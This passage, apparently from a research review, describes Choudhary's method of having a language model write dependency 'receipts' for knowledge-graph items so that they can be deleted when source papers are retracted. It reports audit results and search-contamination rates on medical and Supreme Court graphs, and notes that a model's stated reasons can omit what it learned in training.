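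Instead, Choudhary had the model write a receipt for each item in the same call that created it. A receipt lists alternative sets of source statements, each of which the model reports as sufficient to support the item, much like a node's label in de Kleer's system. When someone withdraws a source, the code keeps an item if at least one of its sets contains no withdrawn source. Updating the whole graph took 1 to 21 milliseconds and required no further model calls. At list prices, writing the receipts would have cost about 30 cents.

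### Testing the receipts

Choudhary then audited the receipts for two deletions. One withdrew the 61 retracted papers, and the other removed every statement that used a type of relation judged unsound. For every merge and summary whose receipt mentioned deleted evidence, the program removed that evidence and asked the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion from the rest. An item counted as alive if the model said yes four or five times, undecided if two or three times, and dead if once or never. The table leaves out undecided items.

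| Item and deletion | Items decided | Receipt agreed with the audit | Receipt kept a dead item | Receipt removed a live item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges, retracted papers | 19 | 68% | 21% | 11% |
| Merges, unsound relation | 26 | 85% | 12% | 4% |
| Whole summaries, retracted papers | 6 | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| Whole summaries, unsound relation | 22 | 36% | 64% | 0% |
| Summary sentences, retracted papers | 61 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
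| Summary sentences, unsound relation | 121 | 88% | 4% | 8% |

The receipts for whole summaries did badly mainly because of their format. Suppose a summary states that the marquee arrives by noon and that the band starts at two. The model lists the road report as support for the first sentence and the band's letter as support for the second, but the program treats them as alternative reasons for the entire summary. If someone withdraws the road report, the program keeps both sentences because the letter remains. Kumar and colleagues' ledger failed in the same way when it treated joint premises as separate reasons.

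With a receipt for each sentence, the program could delete only the sentences that had lost their support and keep at least part of 33 of the 35 affected summaries. The model also wrote more and shorter sentences, 857 averaging seven words instead of 181 averaging 16, and most of the new ones rested on a single source statement. Part of the improvement may therefore come from simpler claims. Choudhary also tried asking only for sets of evidence that supported a whole summary. Those receipts agreed with the audit 100% and 90% of the time, but following them would have deleted every affected summary.

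The samples are small, and the 33% for whole summaries after the retractions is two out of six. Choudhary therefore ran ten more deletions of randomly chosen papers, after which the receipts kept dead items in 18% of 238 merges and 41% of 109 summaries. Summaries still did worse than merges, but the real retractions had made them look worse than usual.

The ranking also held for a graph of 150 US Supreme Court opinions. Merge receipts agreed with the audit 80% and 76% of the time, and summary receipts agreed 44% and 13% of the time. When Claude Opus rather than Sonnet built the cancer graph, its summary receipts kept dead items 8% and 50% of the time, so the size of the problem depends on the model, and all the models came from one company.

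### Contaminated searches

To see how these errors would affect users, Choudhary ran 300 searches on medical topics. A search counted as contaminated if its top ten results included an item the audit had found dead.

| Cleanup method | Contaminated searches, retracted papers | Contaminated searches, unsound relation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 36.8% |
| Delete only claims taken directly from the withdrawn sources | 28.0% | 36.8% |
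| Follow all the receipts | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Follow the receipts, but delete every affected summary | 0.4% | 0.8% |

According to Choudhary, existing programs use the method in the second row. It removes little of the contamination because most of it lies in conclusions built on the deleted claims. Following the receipts removed nearly all of it, though probably in large part because of the links derived by rule, whose receipts are exact because ordinary code wrote them.

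Deleting everything connected to a withdrawn source reduced contamination to zero but lost up to 1.6 percentage points of the valid results. So in this graph, recording alternative support preserved only slightly more valid results.

Choudhary based the policy in the last row on the audit and scored it with the same audit's verdicts. The Supreme Court graph was a fairer test because Choudhary fixed the policy beforehand. On that graph, the policy reduced contaminated searches from 15.7% and 4.7% to zero.

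### Asking a model for its reasons

Choudhary writes that the classical algorithms need "a justification record that only a deterministic engine can write", and that a language model doesn't produce one. This is a version of the claim that getting the dependency graph is the hard part. It holds for models that haven't been asked for reasons, but it is too strong in general, because several of these systems, including Choudhary's own, got usable records by asking the model for its reasons.

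The results depend heavily on whether the text already states the links. In the easiest cases, the model mostly copies down a dependency that a person has already worked out. When users gave the relations in the same session as the verdicts, the model in Tether recorded 99.8% of the true links. When the relations came in separate sessions, the agent published 9.4% to 22.1% of the objects with a failure further up the chain, instead of 0.3%. StateGraph had to infer its links and recovered them much less accurately.

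A receipt is harder to write because the model has to list what was enough for its own conclusion. Unlike EL, a language model can use anything in its prompt or training and list only some of it, as it can in a chain of thought. The audit detects some of these omissions by removing the listed evidence and checking whether the model still reaches the same conclusion.

However, it can't remove what the model learned in training. Suppose a merge rests on one retracted paper, but the model has also learned that the two names refer to the same protein. It will make the merge again without the paper, and the audit will count the merge as alive even if no remaining source supports it. In one variation, Choudhary didn't show the model its earlier conclusion and asked only whether two names meant the same thing. The model then accepted more merges that had lost their listed evidence, apparently based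 on the names and what it had learned in training.

Whether this matters depends on the reason for the deletion. The audit estimates what the model would have concluded if it had never seen the deleted source, which is a reasonable standard for keeping a graph up to date. It isn't enough when someone has a legal right to have their data erased, because the remaining sources must then support whatever stays. To test that, people would have to compare the remaining items with those sources. Choudhary released the materials for this check but had not carried it out.
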